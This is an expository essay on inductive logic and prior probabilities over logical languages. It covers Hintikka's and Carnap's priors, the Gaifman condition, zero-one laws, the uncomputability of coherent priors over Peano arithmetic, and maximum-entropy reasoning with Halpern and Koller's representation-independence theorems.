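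In the mid-1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka took a different approach, which was to give general claims a share of the probability before dividing it among worlds. In a simple version with one property and infinitely many individuals, "everything is F", "nothing is F" and "some things are F and some are not" each get 1/3, and within the third case the reasoner uses Carnap's weighting. If the first n individuals are all F, the second case is impossible and the third has shrunk by a factor of n + 1. The probability of "everything is F" is then

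(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/(3(n + 1))) = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

which is 3/4 after two observations and 0.99 after 98. So the reasoner can come to believe a law. But the method works only for the claims that receive a share at the start. "Exactly one thing is not F" is also a general claim, and it still has probability 0 here. Someone must decide which claims deserve a share, and nothing in the idea of spreading probability evenly settles that.

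### From named individuals to every sentence

Carnap approached the infinite universe through finite ones, and his definition works only when the limits exist. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, started with an infinite universe instead and allowed any coherent probabilities, not just those that treat individuals alike. Let the individuals have names a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. A quantifier-free sentence is one without "for all" or "there exists", such as "a₁ is F and a₂ is not". It concerns only finitely many named individuals, so giving it a probability is fairly easy. Gaifman's theorem makes this enough. If the language has no function symbols, any coherent probabilities for the quantifier-free sentences extend in exactly one way to coherent probabilities for all sentences that obey the rule

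P(something is F) = limit, as n grows, of P(a₁ is F or a₂ is F or … or aₙ is F).

This is the Gaifman condition. Gaifman and Snir trace it to an abstract that Gaifman wrote for a 1960 congress, and say that the logicians Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it. The condition implies a matching rule for "everything is F", with "and" in place of "or".

To see why there is at most one extension, consider "everything stands in relation R to something". The rule for "everything" makes its probability the limit, as m grows, of the probability that each of a₁, …, a_m stands in R to something. The rule for "something" makes each of those probabilities the limit, as n grows, of the probability that each of a₁, …, a_m stands in R to at least one of a₁, …, aₙ. This claim is quantifier-free, so its probability is already fixed. Sentences with more quantifiers need more limits, but the calculation always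 ends with quantifier-free sentences. The proof that an extension exists uses a standard theorem of measure theory by Constantin Carathéodory, which turns the probabilities of quantifier-free sentences into a probability distribution over whole worlds.

The condition is natural if everything has a name. Mercier and colleagues prove that it then follows from the rules of coherence, because "something is F" is true in a world exactly when some named individual is F there. The condition can fail if worlds contain unnamed individuals.

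Function symbols require one more condition. If f is a function, then f(a₁) must be one of the individuals, so the probabilities of "f(a₁) = a₁", "f(a₁) = a₂" and so on must add up to 1. No uniform prior over the values of f can satisfy this condition in an infinite universe, because the total is infinite if every value has the same positive probability and 0 if every value has probability 0.

### Certainty about every general claim

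For a relation R, the infinite version of equal weights is to toss a fair coin for each ordered pair of named individuals. Heads means that the first stands in R to the second. This determines the probability of every quantifier-free sentence, and Gaifman's theorem extends these probabilities to sentences with quantifiers.

Sentences that mention individuals by name get moderate probabilities. For example, "a₁ stands in R to a₂" has probability 1/2. "Everything stands in R to something" has probability 1, because the probability that each of a₁, …, a_m stands in R to at least one of the first n individuals is (1 − 2^−n)^m, which tends to 1 as n grows for any fixed m. "There is something to which everything stands in R" has probability 0, because each candidate would need infinitely many fair coin flips to all land heads.

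Every sentence without names likewise has probability 0 or 1. The proof uses extension axioms. Each of these is the claim that, for any m individuals, some further individual fits a given consistent description of how it is related to them and to itself. Whether a particular candidate fits depends on 2m + 1 tosses, so it fits with probability 1/2^(2m+1). However small this is, there are infinitely many candidates, and the tosses for different candidates are independent, so with probability 1 at least one fits. Each extension axiom therefore has probability 1.

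If every extension axiom is true in two worlds, each with a list of all its individuals, one can match their individuals one at a time, choosing alternately from each world the first individual on its list still without a partner. At every step, an extension axiom guarantees that the other world contains a partner with the right relations to the individuals already matched. The completed matching shows that the two worlds differ only in which individual has which name, so they agree on every sentence without names. The extension axioms therefore prove or refute every such sentence. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, each with probability 1, so a sentence without names has probability 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it.

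Fagin credits Gaifman with showing that the extension axioms prove or refute every sentence. Gaifman used an infinite coin-tossing model that Michael Rabin and Dana Scott had suggested to him, and did not consider finite universes. For those, Yuri Glebskii and three colleagues proved in 1969, and Fagin independently, that the proportion of worlds with n individuals in which a sentence is true tends to 0 or 1 as n grows. This is called the zero-one law. Carnap had already proved a case of it in his 1950 book, for languages with properties but no relations.

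A sentence's probability can approach 0 or 1 very quickly as the number of individuals grows. One example is the sentence "for each individual x there is another individual y such that x stands in R to y, y stands in R to x, and y stands in R to itself". With 100 individuals, the probability that it is false is less than 100 × (7/8)^99, or about 0.02%. The probability that R is symmetric, so that y stands in R to x whenever x stands in R to y, goes to 0 even faster. Ten individuals form 45 pairs, and the probability that R holds in both directions or in neither for every pair is 2^−45, or about one in 35 trillion.

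Changing the weights in the obvious ways makes no difference. Fagin also counted worlds as Carnap's preferred weighting does, treating worlds as one if they differ only in which individual is which, and found that every sentence's probability tends to the same limit as before. Biasing the coin makes no difference either. In *Invariant measures concentrated on countable structures*, Ackerman, Freer and Patel (2012) describe tossing a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to join them by a line. With probability 1, this produces the same network, known as the Rado graph, apart from the labels on the points, whatever the coin's bias, as long as heads and tails are both possible.

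The uniform prior was supposed to express ignorance about R, but it does so only for particular pairs of individuals. A reasoner who adopts it is certain, before seeing any evidence, whether each general claim about R is true. If R is symmetric, she can observe a million pairs without finding an exception and still give symmetry probability 0. A program can compute her certainties by searching for a proof of each claim and a proof of its negation from the extension axioms, because one of the two searches must succeed. The prior is coherent, but the probabilities it assigns to general claims depend only on the assumption of random tosses.

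This is consistent with a theorem of Gaifman and Snir, which applies to the coin-tossing prior too. Suppose a reasoner learns the truth about one atomic sentence after another, eventually covering all of them. Then, with probability 1, the probability she gives to any sentence tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Here "with probability 1" means according to the reasoner's own prior. The coin-tossing prior gives a total probability of 0 to the worlds in which R is symmetric, so the theorem allows convergence to fail in those worlds. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge that convergence of this kind does not justify any particular prior.

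### Two clashes with arithmetic

Certainty about general claims is especially damaging in mathematics, because axioms are mostly general claims. In arithmetic, for example, every number has exactly one successor, the next number. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides, for each ordered pair of individuals x and y, whether y is a successor of x. With n individuals, the probability that a particular one has exactly one successor is n/2^n. For ten individuals this is about 1%, and the probability that all ten have exactly one successor is less than 1 in 10^20. In the infinite universe, each individual has infinitely many successors with probability 1, so the sentence "every number has exactly one successor" has probability 0.

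A reasoner with this prior therefore rejects arithmetic before she starts. She cannot correct the mistake by updating on the sentence, because that would mean dividing by 0. (She could impose axioms on finite universes first and then let the universes grow, but that method has difficulties of its own.)

The result also depends on notation. PA normally uses a function symbol for "the next number", and a function has exactly one value for each input by definition. In that notation, "every number has exactly one successor" is true by logic alone, so changing the symbols raises its probability from 0 to 1. But with the function symbol, the reasoner needs probabilities for the possible successors of each number, and no uniform prior over infinitely many values exists.

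A similar problem arises even for priors that don't use coin flips. Suppose a reasoner is certain that exactly one of the individuals a₁, a₂, a₃, … is zero, and that she treats all individuals alike, as Carnap required. Then "a₁ is zero", "a₂ is zero" and so on must all have the same probability p. At most one of these sentences is true, so np can't exceed 1 for any n, and p must be 0. By the Gaifman condition, "something is zero" then has probability 0, which contradicts her certainty.

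Maximising entropy gives no answer here. If the reasoner spreads the probability evenly over the first n individuals, the entropy is log n. This grows without limit as n increases, so no distribution over all the individuals has the highest entropy.

She could keep the symmetry by giving up the Gaifman condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the corresponding axiom for events as controversial. Under that axiom, the probability that one of infinitely many incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov, who made the axiom standard, said that his choice was arbitrary. Without such a rule, she can treat the named individuals alike by giving probability 0 to each of "a₁ is zero", "a₂ is zero" and so on, while giving probability 1 to "something is zero". But she is then certain of each individual on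 her list that it is not zero.

Ackerman and colleagues showed that a prior can treat all individuals alike and be certain of a given infinite structure exactly when no finite set of individuals in that structure uniquely determines another. The fractions in their usual order meet this condition. The reasoner can get a suitable prior by giving each individual a random point between 0 and 1 and ordering the individuals by their points. The natural numbers do not meet the condition, because their order determines zero as its first member, and the successor relation then determines 1, 2, 3 and so on.

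In arithmetic, exempting zero and treating the other individuals alike does not remove the difficulty. Ackerman, Freer and colleagues (2013), in *Invariant measures via inverse limits of finite structures*, study priors with this weaker symmetry, in which individuals with special names keep their places and all the others are interchangeable. Exactly one of the remaining individuals is the successor of zero, they all have the same chance of being it, and those chances again cannot sum to 1. Exempting that individual too leaves the same problem for its successor.

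Carnap's requirement makes sense for swans or coin tosses, where the order of the individuals is irrelevant, though Gaifman and Snir considered it extremely restrictive even there. Numbers are not interchangeable at all. A reasoner could favour the individuals near the start of the list, for example by giving a₁ a probability of 1/2 of being zero, a₂ 1/4, and so on. This is coherent, but the preference for a₁ rests only on its position in the list. Gaifman and Snir use the numerals 0, 1, 2, … as names and give addition and multiplication their usual meanings in every world, so worlds differ only in properties added to arithmetic, such as "toss number n lands heads". Every true sentence of pure arithmetic then has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, so a reasoner cannot be uncertain about any of them.

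## Gaifman's condition and the demand for computable probabilities

In a series of papers beginning in 1956, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made two demands on theories like Carnap's. As Mercier and colleagues summarise them, the language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be in some sense accessible. Scientific hypotheses use numbers, so the language has to include at least arithmetic. Putnam compared an inductive logic to the design of a "learning machine" that finds regularities in data, which suggests that the probabilities should be computable. Carnap had similar hopes. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) quotes a 1966 passage in which he doubts that a machine could invent scientific theories but expects that one could often calculate how strongly evidence supports a given hypothesis.

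In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild defends computability with the principle that people only have to do what they can do, so nobody is irrational for breaking a rule of reasoning that no program can follow. Jennifer Carr rejects the principle for ideal standards, which describe what a believer with unlimited computing power would think. Lopez-Wild objects that everyone is irrational by such a standard, careful planners and horoscope readers alike. One could reply that the planners come closer to the ideal, but if the ideal is an uncomputable prior, no program can in general calculate how close anybody comes. A program that could do so could also compute the ideal probabilities themselves, by measuring their distance from 0.

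### A language that includes arithmetic

Gaifman and Snir largely met the first demand. Their worlds share the same arithmetic and differ only in empirical matters such as coin tosses. In their language, we can state that half of all tosses land heads in the long run, that the sequence of tosses is random in one of several precise senses, or that some program would produce it. Every number has a numeral, so the Gaifman condition holds and the probabilities of quantifier-free sentences determine all the others, as in Gaifman's 1964 theorem.

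In a language this rich, a computable prior always rules out some consistent hypotheses in advance. Suppose a reasoner's probabilities for tosses are computable and she gives every finite run of tosses a positive probability. A program can then build a sequence by calculating, before each toss, her probability of heads given the tosses so far, to within 0.1, and picking whichever outcome looks less probable. Her probability for that outcome is at most 0.6, so her probability for the first 100 tosses of the sequence is at most 0.6^100, which is less than 1 in 10^22. By the Gaifman condition, she gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that all the tosses follow the sequence. The language can express this hypothesis because the sequence is the output of a program, and no finite number of tosses could refute the hypothesis if it were true.

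Putnam used an argument of this kind against Carnap, and Sterkenburg reports that philosophers generally take it to show that no prediction method can perform well in all cases. Gaifman and Snir prove more generally that a less dogmatic prior, one that gives positive probability to more kinds of consistent sentence, has to be a more complex function. According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman credits Putnam with discovering this trade-off between dogmatism and complexity and thinks philosophers have neglected it.

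### Certainty about every arithmetical sentence

Gaifman and Snir's reasoner is certain of every truth of arithmetic because all her possible worlds have the same numbers. One might try to allow doubt by counting every model of PA as a possible world, including models with extra "numbers" that no numeral names. The prior would then have to be coherent relative to PA and satisfy the Gaifman condition, with the numerals as names.

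Mercier and colleagues prove that any such prior still gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers, using the fact that every sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front.

- A sentence without quantifiers, such as 2 + 2 = 4, is a matter of calculation. PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so coherence gives it probability 1 or 0.
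- Suppose that "some number has F" is true. Then "n has F" is true for some particular n. That sentence has one quantifier fewer, so it already has probability 1, and it implies "some number has F", which must have probability 1 too.
- Suppose that "some number has F" is false. Then "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on are all false, and each has probability 0. The probability that at least one of finitely many sentences is true is no more than the sum of their probabilities, which is 0 here. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of "some number has F" is the limit of these values, which is also 0.
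- "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so its probability is 1 minus a value that is already known to be 0 or 1.

(Mercier and colleagues' printed statement multiplies the probabilities of incompatible sentences where it should add them, but their proof uses the correct rule. They also start the induction from sentences of the form "some number has F", where coherence alone is not enough, because PA does not refute all the false ones.)

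The sentence "PA is consistent" states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it proves for each number that the number does not encode such a proof. Each of these instances then has probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives the general claim probability 1 too, though PA cannot prove it. Goodstein's theorem gets probability 1 for a similar reason. The condition was meant to exclude completions that contain "some number has F" along with the negation of every instance. By the same induction, every completion except the set of true sentences has this defect for some F, so the condition excludes all the others and leaves the reasoner certain whether each sentence is true.

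A prior of this kind cannot even be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. A set of numbered sentences is definable in arithmetic when some formula is true of exactly the numbers of its members. The theorems of PA form a definable set, because "some number encodes a proof of sentence number x" is a formula of arithmetic. Limit computable quantities are also definable, as are quantities obtained by taking any fixed number of further limits. But Alfred Tarski proved that the set of true sentences is not definable. If a formula T defined it, one could construct a sentence L equivalent to "T does not hold of the number of L", and L would be true exactly when it was not true. A formula that defined the prior could be used to define truth, since the true sentences are the ones with probability 1. The Gaifman condition takes one limit for every quantifier, and since sentences can have any number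 of quantifiers, no fixed number of limits is enough.

### Defining only the probabilities of tosses

Arithmetic cannot define Gaifman and Snir's priors in full, so they call a prior definable if arithmetic can define its values for "elementary" sentences, which combine claims such as "toss number 7 lands heads" using "and", "or" and "not". For example, if a coin lands heads with probability p, a particular sequence of k heads and m tails has probability p^k(1 − p)^m, which a program can calculate if p is computable. The probabilities of elementary sentences determine those of all other sentences, so Gaifman and Snir measure the complexity of the whole prior by the complexity of its values for elementary sentences.

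Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. Elementary sentences contain numerals but no other arithmetic and no quantifiers. Consider the sentence "toss number 1 lands heads, and every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". With a fair coin, its probability is 1/2 if the claim about primes is true and 0 if it is false. Knowing the probabilities of all the elementary sentences does not help anyone find out which.

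One compromise is to also define the prior on arithmetical sentences up to some limit of complexity, since arithmetic can define truth for any such fragment. Mercier and colleagues reject this as well. For the prior to be computable, the fragment would have to contain only sentences with bounded quantifiers, such as "every number below 1,000 has F", and a program can check those anyway.

Gaifman and Snir's definition suits a statistician who takes mathematics for granted and wants to know about the coin, but it doesn't help someone who is uncertain about the mathematics.

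### Coherence alone is already uncomputable

The remaining option is to give up the Gaifman condition. The condition follows if all the worlds contain the same named individuals, so a reasoner who drops it must also allow worlds with unnamed numbers. Mercier and colleagues then require only coherence relative to PA.

This lets the reasoner give "PA is consistent" a probability of 1/2 while being certain, for each number, that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Checking numbers one at a time cannot make her more confident in the general claim, because updating on a result she was already certain of changes nothing. The same is true of the claim about even numbers and primes, since PA proves or refutes each of its instances.

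No program can compute such a prior, even roughly. Suppose a program could approximate P(A) to within 1/4 for every sentence A. It would output at least 3/4 for a theorem and at most 1/4 for a refutable sentence. Let S be the program that outputs "yes" if this approximation is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. S always stops, and it outputs "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. Its output for independent sentences doesn't matter.

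To see that S cannot exist, let A(e) be the sentence "program e, given its own text as input, outputs 0". PA can verify any finished computation, so it proves A(e) if the output is 0 and refutes A(e) if the output is 1. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program e, applies S to A(e), and outputs 1 if S gives "yes" and 0 if S gives "no". D always stops, so it outputs 0 or 1 when given its own text.

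- If D outputs 0, then PA proves A(D). So S gives "yes", and D outputs 1.
- If D outputs 1, then PA refutes A(D). So S gives "no", and D outputs 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such S exists, and no program can find P(A) to within 1/4 for every A. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable, meaning that no program that always stops can accept every theorem and reject every refutable sentence.

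The same argument works for any guaranteed error below 1/2, not just 1/4, because S depends only on which side of 1/2 the approximation is on. A program that outputs 1/2 for every sentence guarantees an error of at most 1/2, and no program can guarantee a smaller error for arithmetic as a whole.

These limits apply to every coherent prior over arithmetic, whether it is uniform, has maximum entropy or favours short sentences. The proof uses only the rules that theorems get probability 1 and refutable sentences get 0, so a reasoner who wants computable probabilities has to break at least one of them. Dropping the rule that probabilities add up would not help, because the proof does not use it.

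The trouble comes from arithmetic. The coin-tossing prior for a relation R is computable and coherent relative to logic alone, but it assigns arithmetic probability zero from the start.

### Priors that a program can approach

A program can still approach a coherent prior in the limit. No program can decide at every step of the Lindenbaum construction whether PA and the sentences already accepted refute the next one. But a program can imitate the construction using the refutations it has found so far, and revise its choices when it finds another. It accepts the first sentence until it finds a refutation, so that choice changes at most once. Each change to an earlier choice forces it to reconsider the later ones, but the choices for the first k sentences change at most 2^k − 1 times. Every choice therefore settles eventually, though the program cannot determine whether the latest change was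 the last.

Mercier and colleagues build a prior by running this construction several times from different starting assumptions, such as "toss number 1 lands heads" and "toss number 1 lands tails", and mixing the resulting completions with different weights. The mixture is limit computable and updating can change it, which is all they set out to show. But it is still very dogmatic. If it mixes two completions, learning one sentence on which they differ makes the reasoner certain of everything else. Any mixture of finitely many completions gives probability 0 to most of the incompatible parts into which an independent sentence splits. Tossing a coin wherever the construction leaves a choice gives a prior that avoids this problem. That prior is also limit computable, because the probability of the kth sentence depends on only finitely many facts about which combinations are consistent.

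Mercier and colleagues claim that limit computability is the best one can get. They prove that no program can approach all the values of a coherent prior over PA from below, or all of them from above. If a program could approach every probability from below, its lower bounds for "not A" would give upper bounds for A, because the two probabilities sum to 1. One could then compute P(A) to any accuracy by running the program on both sentences until the bounds were close enough together. The inseparability argument shows that this is impossible.

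Their own proof uses completions of PA. Given a computable prior, a program could go through the sentences in order, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the joint probability of its choices stays positive. At least one option always works, and the program can find one by calculating the probabilities accurately enough. The choices would never contradict PA or each other, so together they would form a completion of PA, but no program can list the members of such a completion.

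The bound is tight only on the fairly coarse scale that Mercier and colleagues use. Logicians also compare uncomputable sets by asking whether a program that could look up the members of one could work out the members of another. By this measure, Jockusch and Soare (1972) showed that some completion of PA is exactly as hard as the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually stop. They also showed that no completion is exactly as hard as an enumerable set that is easier than the halting problem. Another of their theorems from the same period implies that some completions are nevertheless easier than the halting problem. Some limit computable priors are therefore closer to being computable than others, though none is computable.

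Mercier and colleagues argue that limit computability is of little use to a reasoner who has to stop and act. At any given moment, she cannot even tell whether the current approximation is too high or too low. They consider the reply that statisticians also rely on methods that are exactly right only in the limit, but statisticians can calculate how quickly those methods improve. A poll of 1,000 people chosen at random has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a pollster who wants a smaller margin can work out how many more people to ask.

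A reasoner with a limit computable prior cannot compute how long to wait for its approximation of P(A) to become accurate. If a program could calculate, for each sentence A, a time after which the approximation stays within 1/4 of P(A), it could wait that long and report the result. But no program can find P(A) to within 1/4 for every A, so any computable waiting rule stops too early for some sentences. Updating on evidence doesn't help, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two prior probabilities, so it is also limit computable and has the same drawback.

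The approximations might still be sensible probabilities themselves. This depends on the program that produces them, not on the prior they approach, because many programs, good and bad, approach the same prior. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for something between full coherence and complete ignorance of logic. For example, one could require a reasoner who has learned A, and that A implies B, to be certain of B, without requiring her to be certain of theorems that nobody has proved yet.

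### Drawing a completion at random

A reasoner who cannot calculate a coherent prior might try to sample from one. She would run a program that uses coin tosses to produce completions of PA many times, and estimate the probability of A by how often A came out true. The inseparability argument rules out a program that always succeeds, because one could calculate the chance of each outcome from the tosses, which would make the prior computable. This argument alone does not rule out a program that succeeds only occasionally.

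Randomness does help with some tasks that no ordinary program can perform. In a simple example from Bienvenu and Porter's *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), endless coin tosses produce, with probability 1, a sequence that no program can produce. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes an artificial theory that is closer to the case of PA. No program can list the axioms of any completion of this theory, but a program can list pairs of axioms such that choosing one from each pair at random gives a completion with probability 99%.

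Karel de Leeuw and three colleagues proved in 1956 that if a program using coin tosses has a positive probability of producing a particular infinite sequence, then some program can produce that sequence without coin tosses. This theorem applies only to a single sequence, and PA has infinitely many completions, so it does not rule out a program producing one of them by chance.

Jockusch and Soare proved that a program that tosses coins has probability 0 of producing a completion. Their theorem follows from the inseparability argument by taking a vote. Suppose that some program has a positive probability of success. By a standard theorem of measure theory, some finite series of tosses raises the probability of success from then on above 2/3. With those tosses fixed, we can classify a sentence A by simulating the possible remaining tosses until the outcomes in which the program has labelled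 A have a total probability above 2/3. We then give A the label that has the greater probability among those outcomes.

If A is a theorem or refutable, a wrong label can come only from tosses that do not lead to a completion. These have a total probability below 1/3, so wrong labels are in the minority. The vote therefore gives "true" for every theorem and "false" for every refutable sentence, and it always finishes. No program can do this, so the original probability of success must be 0.

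Bienvenu and Porter show that even the probability of labelling just the first n sentences in a way that agrees with some completion tends to 0 as n grows, at a rate that a program can calculate. Levin gives a sharper bound using a universal program, which can run any yes-or-no program on any input and gives no answer when that program never stops. A program that uses coin tosses has probability at most c/2^n, for some constant c, of answering all 2^n inputs of n binary digits while agreeing with the universal program wherever the universal program gives an answer. A completion of PA would supply such answers, so the bound limits the chance of producing one.

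Random guessing can almost reach Levin's bound. A program can guess how many of the inputs ever get an answer by choosing a random integer from 0 to 2^n. It then runs the universal program on all the inputs until it has that many answers, and answers the rest arbitrarily. If the guess is right, which happens with probability 1/(2^n + 1), all the answers are acceptable. In effect, the program needs about n bits of information that it can get only by luck.

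Levin makes this precise with mutual information, which is roughly the number of digits saved by describing two things together instead of separately. He proves that any set of acceptable answers to all the n-digit inputs contains nearly n digits of information about one particular number that can be defined mathematically but that no program can calculate. Neither calculation nor coin tossing can be expected to increase the information a sequence contains about a fixed target.

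Levin then extends the conclusion beyond programs. In 1961 Gödel suggested that mathematicians might reflect on what their concepts mean and keep finding new axioms evident until they could settle every clearly posed yes-or-no question. Levin argues against this hope with what he calls the Independence Postulate. According to this postulate, a sequence that can be located in the physical world with a short set of directions contains very little information about any sequence with a short mathematical definition. This would rule out a completion of PA from any source, including human insight. Levin admits that nobody can prove the postulate, and he compares it to the principle that one cannot generate power from uniform heat. Someone who rejects it can still share Gödel's hope, but must suppose that mathematicians have access to information that neither calculation nor chance could supply.

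## Maximum entropy in logical languages, 1989 to 2023

No program can compute a coherent prior over all of arithmetic, but a reasoner can apply Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy to a short list of sentences. She chooses the most even distribution that fits what she knows. Suppose she has grounds for P(A) = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.3 and knows of no connection between A and B. A coherent distribution can give "A and B" any probability from 0.1 to 0.3. The maximum entropy distribution gives it 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, because any correlation between A and B would lower the entropy.

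### The case for maximum entropy

In 1990 the logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská gave an axiomatic argument for the method. They considered languages with finitely many atoms, which are sentence letters not built from other sentences, and looked for a rule that takes constraints on probabilities and returns one distribution satisfying them. According to Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, they proved that maximising entropy is the only rule that obeys a certain set of principles, which includes these:

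- Renaming: relabelling the possible worlds does not change any probabilities.
- Irrelevant information: a constraint that uses only other atoms does not affect the probability of A.
- Independence: if the reasoner knows only the probability of C and the probabilities of A and of B given C, she multiplies the last two to get the probability of "A and B" given C.

Maximum entropy is also language invariant, meaning that adding atoms the constraints don't mention doesn't change the probabilities of sentences in the original language. Other sensible-looking rules lack this property, such as averaging all the distributions that satisfy the constraints. Suppose the reasoner knows only that A is at least as likely as not. If A is the only atom, P(A) can be anything from 1/2 to 1, and the average is 3/4. If the language also contains an unused atom B, she averages over distributions on four worlds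 instead of two, and P(A) drops to 11/16. Maximising entropy gives 1/2 in both cases. Carnap's preferred weighting also lacks language invariance, since adding the unused property G lowered a prediction from 3/4 to 2/3.

Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, defends the method by appeal to worst-case loss. Suppose a reasoner loses −log p when a possibility she gave probability p turns out to be true. With four open possibilities and logarithms to base 2, she loses 2 bits whichever is true if she gives them equal probability. Any other distribution gives some possibility less than 1/4, and she loses more than 2 bits if that one is true. Williamson reports a theorem that extends this to cases with constraints. If finitely many constraints on sentences without quantifiers capture everything she knows, the distribution with the highest entropy has the lowest worst-case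 expected loss.

The independence and worst-case arguments for maximum entropy are both weaker for mathematics than for dice. Under the independence principle, a reasoner treats A and B as unrelated when she knows of no relation between them, but A may imply B by a proof that nobody has found. In that case, she gives "A and not B" a positive probability although it is impossible. Similarly, the axioms may refute the worst case she guards against.

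### Splitting a possibility

Some changes of vocabulary don't affect probabilities. For example, someone could replace the atoms A and B with A and C, where C means "A or B but not both". B is then true when exactly one of A and C is true. The two vocabularies describe the same four worlds, each with probability 1/4, so every claim keeps its probability. Adding an abbreviation, such as a new symbol for "A and B", doesn't change these probabilities either, because it creates no new worlds as long as the reasoner takes the definition into account.

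But describing a sentence in finer detail can change its probability. Suppose a reasoner has neither proved nor refuted a conjecture about all numbers, and let R be "the conjecture has a counterexample". If R is an atom and she has no constraints, P(R) = 1/2. She could instead write R as "R₁ or R₂", where the atom R₁ is "there is a counterexample below a trillion" and the atom R₂ is "there is a counterexample at or above a trillion". R is then true in three of the four worlds, so P(R) = 3/4.

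| Possibilities that the language distinguishes | Number of worlds | P(R) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or none | 2 | 1/2 |
| Whether there is a counterexample below a trillion, and whether there is one at or above it | 4 | 3/4 |
| Smallest counterexample below a trillion, smallest at or above it, or none | 3 | 2/3 |
| Whether there is a counterexample in each of ten ranges | 1,024 | 1023/1024 |
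| Counterexample, none and PA proves the conjecture, or none and PA does not prove it | 3 | 1/3 |

She has the same evidence about the conjecture in every row. She can make a counterexample as probable as she likes by choosing how to divide the numbers into ranges, or as improbable as she likes by distinguishing more ways for the conjecture to be true.

In Halpern and Koller's everyday version, an object is colourful with probability 1/2 if "colourful" is an atom, but 7/8 if "colourful" means "red, blue or green" and the colours are atoms. They also show that maximum entropy gives the same answers before and after a restatement exactly when the uniform priors over the old and new worlds agree about every old claim. This holds if each old world splits into the same number of new ones. Adding an unused atom splits every world in two, so the answers stay the same. Replacing R with R₁ and R₂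 can change them, because it splits the world where R is true into three but leaves the other world whole.

### Halpern and Koller's theorems

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1961 that inductive methods should not depend on the choice of language, but Stephen Barker pointed out that Salmon's own preferred method did depend on it. In a paper whose first version appeared in 1995, Halpern and Koller proved that any rule that is independent of language in this way supports very few conclusions.

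Their results cover any rule that takes constraints on probabilities and returns a set of distributions satisfying them, possibly just one. The rule must apply to spaces of every finite size from two worlds up, and to the combination of any two spaces it applies to. A restatement translates each claim into the new vocabulary and preserves "and", "or" and "not". It is faithful if one translated claim implies another exactly when the original claims did, so the translation adds no logical information. A rule is representation independent if no faithful restatement changes its conclusions.

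The first theorem covers premises that only assign probability 1 to some claim. If a representation-independent rule infers from such premises that P(S) lies strictly between two numbers, then the premises already logically imply that P(S) lies between those numbers or equals one of them. So if the premises neither imply nor refute S, the rule can infer at most that P(S) is between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the rule gives an unexplained atom R a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, when there are no premises. Let L₁ be "the smallest counterexample is below a trillion" and L₂ be "the smallest counterexample is at or above a trillion". As far as logic is concerned, L₁, L₂, and "L₁ or L₂" are all faithful translations of R, so each must get probability p. But L₁ and L₂ are incompatible, so the probability of "L₁ or L₂" must also be 2p. Then p = 2p, which is impossible for a positive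 p.

Maximum entropy treats claims in separate vocabularies as independent by default. Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent rule can do this, assuming only that the rule accepts premises of the form "P(S) is between α and β".

A stricter requirement, called robustness, is that linking the old vocabulary to a new one should never change a conclusion if the link by itself puts no constraint on the old vocabulary. A third theorem shows that a robust rule can conclude essentially nothing beyond what logic gives, even from premises about probabilities. The theorem assumes that the rule accepts premises of the form just described, combinations of any premises it accepts, and the same premises in a larger vocabulary.

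Some representation-independent rules do go beyond logic when the premises contain probabilities, though not usefully. One of Halpern and Koller's examples strengthens "P(S) is at least 1/4" to "P(S) is at least 1/3" and adds nothing else. Even these rules don't help in pure mathematics, because proofs establish only certainties. If a reasoner has only proofs, the first theorem applies to everything she knows.

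### Is the choice of language evidence?

One response is that the probabilities should depend on the language. Williamson argues that languages develop to help people describe and reason about the world efficiently, so a language carries implicit evidence about the world. Halpern and Koller are partly sympathetic. Machine learning researchers have long accepted that no method can learn from examples without some bias, and the choice of vocabulary could be one source of it.

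But they also give a counterexample. Two agents have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but both can talk about the distance to a tree. Neither has observed anything yet. If their languages count as evidence, the agents may have to disagree about the distance, and each would have to change its mind if they swapped sensors.

The argument from language has some force in mathematics. Mathematicians name ideas that have proved useful, so the short name "prime" is a sign that primes matter. But this doesn't help with the conjecture, because anyone can divide the numbers at a trillion, and the division gives no information about whether there is a counterexample on either side.

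Halpern and Koller's own solution is to decide which restatements are reasonable and require the same answers only for those. For example, one could sort the atoms into groups and use every prior that treats the groups as independent. The conclusions are then the same under any faithful restatement that keeps each claim within its group. However, this method no longer gives each claim a unique probability, and somebody still has to choose the groups. The groups are hard to separate in arithmetic, where a theorem about primes may depend on a fact about complex numbers.

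### Counting finite worlds

First-order logic can express the connection between "every number has F" and "7 has F", which a language of atoms cannot, because atoms have no internal structure. In *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994) study what they call the random-worlds method, a way of getting probabilities from premises in a first-order language that can also express statistics. They treat all the worlds with N individuals that satisfy the premises as equally likely and find the fraction in which a claim is true. The claim's probability is the limit of this fraction as N grows.

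In one of their examples, all patients with hepatitis have jaundice, about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, about 25% of patients have blue eyes, and a patient called Eric has jaundice. The method gives a probability of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis and 0.25 that he has blue eyes. It treats the two as independent, so the probability that he has both is 0.2.

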